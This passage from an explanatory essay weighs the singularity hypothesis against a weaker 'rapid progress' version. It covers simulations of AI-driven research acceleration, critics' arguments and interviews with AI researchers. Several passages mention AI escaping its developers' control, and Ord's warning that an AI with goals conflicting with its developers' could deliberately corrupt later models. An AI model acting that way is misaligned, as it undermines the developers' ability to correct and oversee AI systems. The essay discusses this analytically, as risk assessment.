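| 2 years | 5 | 32-fold |
| 1 year | 9 | 512-fold |
| 6 months | 16 | 65,536-fold |
| 1 month | 78 | 3 × 10²³-fold |

None of the four cases produces a singularity. AI researchers never beat the original pace if the minimum is two years, but if it is one month, the computers would probably reach a physical limit long before the ten years were over. We therefore learn very little about how large growth could become by proving that it can't become infinite.

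Von Foerster's equation began to fail before the population had doubled from its 1960 level. An equation for AI progress might fail just as early, or it might hold until AI was thousands of times as capable. When it failed would depend on how far AI was from its ceiling when the acceleration began and on how short its generations could become.

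## How fast and how far could it go, and would a milder speed-up matter as much?

An acceleration that stops well short of infinity could still pack several years of progress into one. How likely this is depends on how much faster research goes when AI takes it over, whether the pace then rises or falls, and how much room for improvement remains. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulation for Forethought uses a range for each of these:

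| Input | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress just after AI takes over, compared with the recent pace | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns ratio, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room left for better software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 to 16 years | About 10 years |

Each simulation run starts when AI can do all of a company's AI research, and hardware stays fixed from then on. The input values come from log-uniform distributions, so an initial speed-up of 2 to 4 times is as likely as one of 16 to 32 times. In about 60 percent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress took place in one year, and in about 20 percent, at least ten years did.

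A year of progress here means what better software and more hardware have recently achieved together in a year. Software has contributed about half of that, so it has to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one.

### Which assumptions drive the result?

If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant after the first jump. A jump of at least six times then produces three years of progress in one, and the chance of drawing a jump that large is about 60 percent. The milder result therefore requires only a large jump when AI takes over, with no acceleration afterward.

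Fitting ten years of progress into one is much harder. At a constant pace, it would take a jump in speed of at least 20 times and room for at least ten more years' worth of progress, and only about 8 percent of draws have both. Yet it happens in 20 percent of the simulation's runs, so in most of those the pace must keep rising, which requires an r above 1.

The limit on software matters just as much for this result. In about half of the draws, it leaves room for less than ten years of progress, whatever the value of r. Davidson and Houlden based their range for the limit on interviews about how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain. In reply to a reader, one of them agreed that the true uncertainty is much greater than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. If the range also extended further downward, early stops would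 become more likely too.

Physical limits probably leave AI a great deal of room to improve. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues suggest that feedback loops could raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, before reaching those limits. But AI may run out of feasible improvements long before then.

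The simulation also assumes that AI has already automated all AI research, so its percentages leave out the chance that this never happens. Tadepalli's newer model, in which people always keep some of the tasks, is less favorable to acceleration. Its median ratios for efficiency and capability are both above 1, but the median of the lower ratio from each simulation is 0.99. That is too close to 1 to conclude that progress would slow, but it shows that a forecast based on only one ratio can easily be too optimistic.

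### How much evidence should a singularity need?

Thorstad thinks defenders of the singularity hypothesis have a heavy burden of proof. Many of them expect machines at least a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as people, and Chalmers considers a machine that is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, so a rapid explosion requires much faster growth that continues through many rounds of improvement.

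Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is improbable before we look at the evidence. He argues that its defenders therefore need many excellent reasons to think such growth will happen. Showing that it is physically possible, that nothing rules it out, or that a few considerations point towards it isn't enough. He believes they also have to overcome specific obstacles, such as ideas becoming harder to find.

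This argument depends heavily on the starting probability. Suppose we find evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Someone who started at one chance in 1,000 should now give the hypothesis a probability of about 1 percent, while someone who started at one in ten should think it slightly more likely than not.

Thorstad's low starting probability is reasonable if we compare a singularity with other growth processes, very few of which have kept accelerating over many orders of magnitude. A defender of the singularity hypothesis can answer that human population growth is the only one of these processes that produced its own researchers, and that it accelerated for a very long time. With so few comparable cases, we can't calculate the right starting probability.

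His argument is still convincing against predictions of growth over many orders of magnitude. AI's rapid progress in 2026 shows that companies can use AI to help improve AI, but nobody has yet shown that this loop can sustain itself for even a few generations on fixed hardware. His argument is much weaker against a prediction of three years of progress in one year, which needs only a temporary burst.

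### A weaker hypothesis

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use this difference in *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics. They separate a strong singularity hypothesis, which includes the ambitious assumptions about growth, from a weak one, which requires a less extreme period of rapid progress. They argue that the weak hypothesis has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also argue that the strong one is plausible, using data on machine learning and a mathematical model of when such growth would occur.

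The usual objections become weaker over a short period. If every doubling of ability takes 10 percent longer than the last, the fourth takes 33 percent longer than the first, but the fortieth takes 41 times as long. A bottleneck that limits research to ten times its old speed would prevent a singularity in the strict sense, but it would still allow a company to make several years of progress in one year.

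Whether the weak hypothesis is nearly as worrying depends on how capable an AI must be to be dangerous. A short burst of progress might be enough if an AI only somewhat better than the best human experts could break into important computer systems or escape its developers' control. It would be much less dangerous if doing those things required an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. The case for the weak hypothesis therefore needs evidence about both how fast AI will improve and what slightly superhuman systems could do.

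*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* also favors the milder version. It calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety.

### Does the weak version deserve the name?

Chalmers defines a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence" (intelligence far above the human level), in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. AI could improve rapidly in this way but stop before it reached superintelligence.

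METR's time horizon, now about a week of human work, gives a rough idea of what three years of progress might mean. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow to about eight months. At the recent rate of one every 3.6 months, it would grow to about 20 years. Either increase would transform software development if it happened within a single year, but the second is much closer to what Chalmers has in mind.

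Even a 20-year horizon in software would not count as a singularity unless the burst of progress also took AI far beyond people in many other fields. If AI progress merely doubled in speed for two years and then slowed down, "a period of rapid AI progress" would be a better description. Such a period could still matter a great deal for safety.

According to Thorstad, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it happens within minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years. Nearly all the scenarios in Davidson and Houlden's main results are moderate by this standard, so an argument that AI can't become superintelligent over a weekend doesn't count against them.

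### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits and elsewhere in industry.

| View | Number out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is one of the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
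| AI may develop faster than people can understand or control it | 17 |
| Technical constraints are a reason to doubt explosive growth | 16 |
| AI can't achieve recursive self-improvement | 2 |

At least 11 people must have considered automated AI research a severe risk but doubted that growth would be explosive. Their answers fit the weak hypothesis better than the strong one. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth, so even the researchers who accepted the idea were not necessarily predicting a singularity in the strict sense.

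Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Computing power was the most commonly mentioned constraint, coming up in 11 interviews. Many also thought that coming up with research ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out, although two said the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

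Both groups have reasons to hold the views they do. Company researchers see new results first, but their employers need to impress investors, and people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Academics have seen many of the field's promises go unmet, and some said that colleagues might ridicule them for discussing an intelligence explosion.

The sample probably overrepresents people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only 14 percent agreed to take part. They found seven participants through publications on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The results help explain why researchers hold different views, but we can't use them to estimate what share of all AI researchers holds each view.

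The interviews are also more than a year old. One company researcher suggested watching for a time horizon of 40 hours, then "maybe" five doublings away. AI reached roughly that level by November 2026. A doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that transform a field, because people can rarely recognize such ideas in advance. AI's proofs of famous conjectures have weakened this doubt for mathematics, but the 2026 tests of AI research have not weakened it for the field of AI.

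Public forecasts vary even more. Elon Musk and Sam Altman say the singularity has already arrived. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* compared this claim with results on ARC-AGI, a test of how well AI learns unfamiliar skills from visual puzzles. On July 24, the best model scored 30.2 percent, while people generally score close to 100. Companies have released stronger models since then. The score also showed only what AI couldn't yet do and didn't measure how fast it was improving.

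*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes AI automating AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. But the forecasting model behind it gives at least a 10 percent chance that superintelligence will arrive after 2100. Economists usually forecast slower change, and even the 13 percent growth in Charles Jones's fastest case would be far from a singularity in the strict sense.

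### Less time, larger jumps and wider leads

Faster progress would change the risks of AI even if its abilities leveled off at the same point. The table compares progress over a given time at the recent pace and at ten times that pace, measured in years of progress at the recent pace.

| Period | At the recent pace | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Three months between two models | 0.25 years | 2.5 years |
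| Six months by which one company leads another | 0.5 years | 5 years |
| One year in which a government writes a new rule | 1 year | 10 years |

Suppose a new model has a hidden fault, and its developers take four months to find it. If each generation takes a year, they can fix it before the next model is ready, but if each takes a month, the faulty model and its successors will already have helped build four more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord warns that an AI whose goals conflict with its developers' might even deliberately corrupt all later models.

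Larger jumps between models would also give people fewer chances to learn from small failures. If AI improves gradually, people may first see a dangerous behavior in a system too weak to do much harm, but if each new model represents several years of progress, the first system to behave that way may already be very capable.

Ord expects AI to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. One likely reason is that computers can quickly check many improvements in ability, whereas company boards, courts and legislatures still need time to deliberate. Faster progress doesn't automatically mean less safety, though, because AI could speed up safety research too.

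A company six months ahead would gain more from its lead as progress accelerated. It would have twice its rival's ability if ability doubled every six months, but about 1,000 times as much if ability doubled ten times in that period. If the leader reached a ceiling, the rival would catch up six months later, or sooner if the leader's methods leaked. How much a temporary gap matters depends on what the leader could do with it. For example, it might find flaws in other countries' computer systems before they could defend themselves.

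Outsiders might not know how large the gap was. Field and colleagues asked researchers what companies would do with models that could greatly speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. One suggested that $100,000 of computing power might produce research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries, in which case a company could gain more by using its models than by selling access to them.

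The source of the acceleration would also affect who gained power. Davidson and colleagues expect a software intelligence explosion to concentrate power in one country or company. If progress also depended on new chips, robots and factories, more countries and industries would share power.

Ord lists several possible restrictions, including limits on how much AI's abilities may increase each month and mandatory pauses when they reach certain levels. The researchers in the interviews disagreed about such fixed limits. One said that a more precisely defined limit may have less to do with the danger. For example, a company could stay below a limit on one benchmark while its models became dangerous in some other way. Almost all the researchers favored more transparency.

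### Would most of the world have to wait anyway?

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people often confuse rapidly improving models with a rapidly improving economy. Businesses still have to put the models to use, and removing people from both physical and digital work would be very hard. The essay argues that this would take time even with much better robots, because so much would still depend on the pace of human life.

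This is a good reason to doubt that a year with three years' worth of AI progress would also bring three years' worth of economic or medical progress. A hospital can't retrain its staff each time a new model comes out, and drug trials would still take years. Customers, regulators and workers would also have more time to respond if AI's effects reached them slowly.

Slower progress in other fields would delay many of the benefits of faster AI progress, but some of the most worrying effects could arrive almost as soon as the models did. A company can use a new model for AI research before anyone outside the company knows it exists, and attackers can use one to break into computers that are already online.
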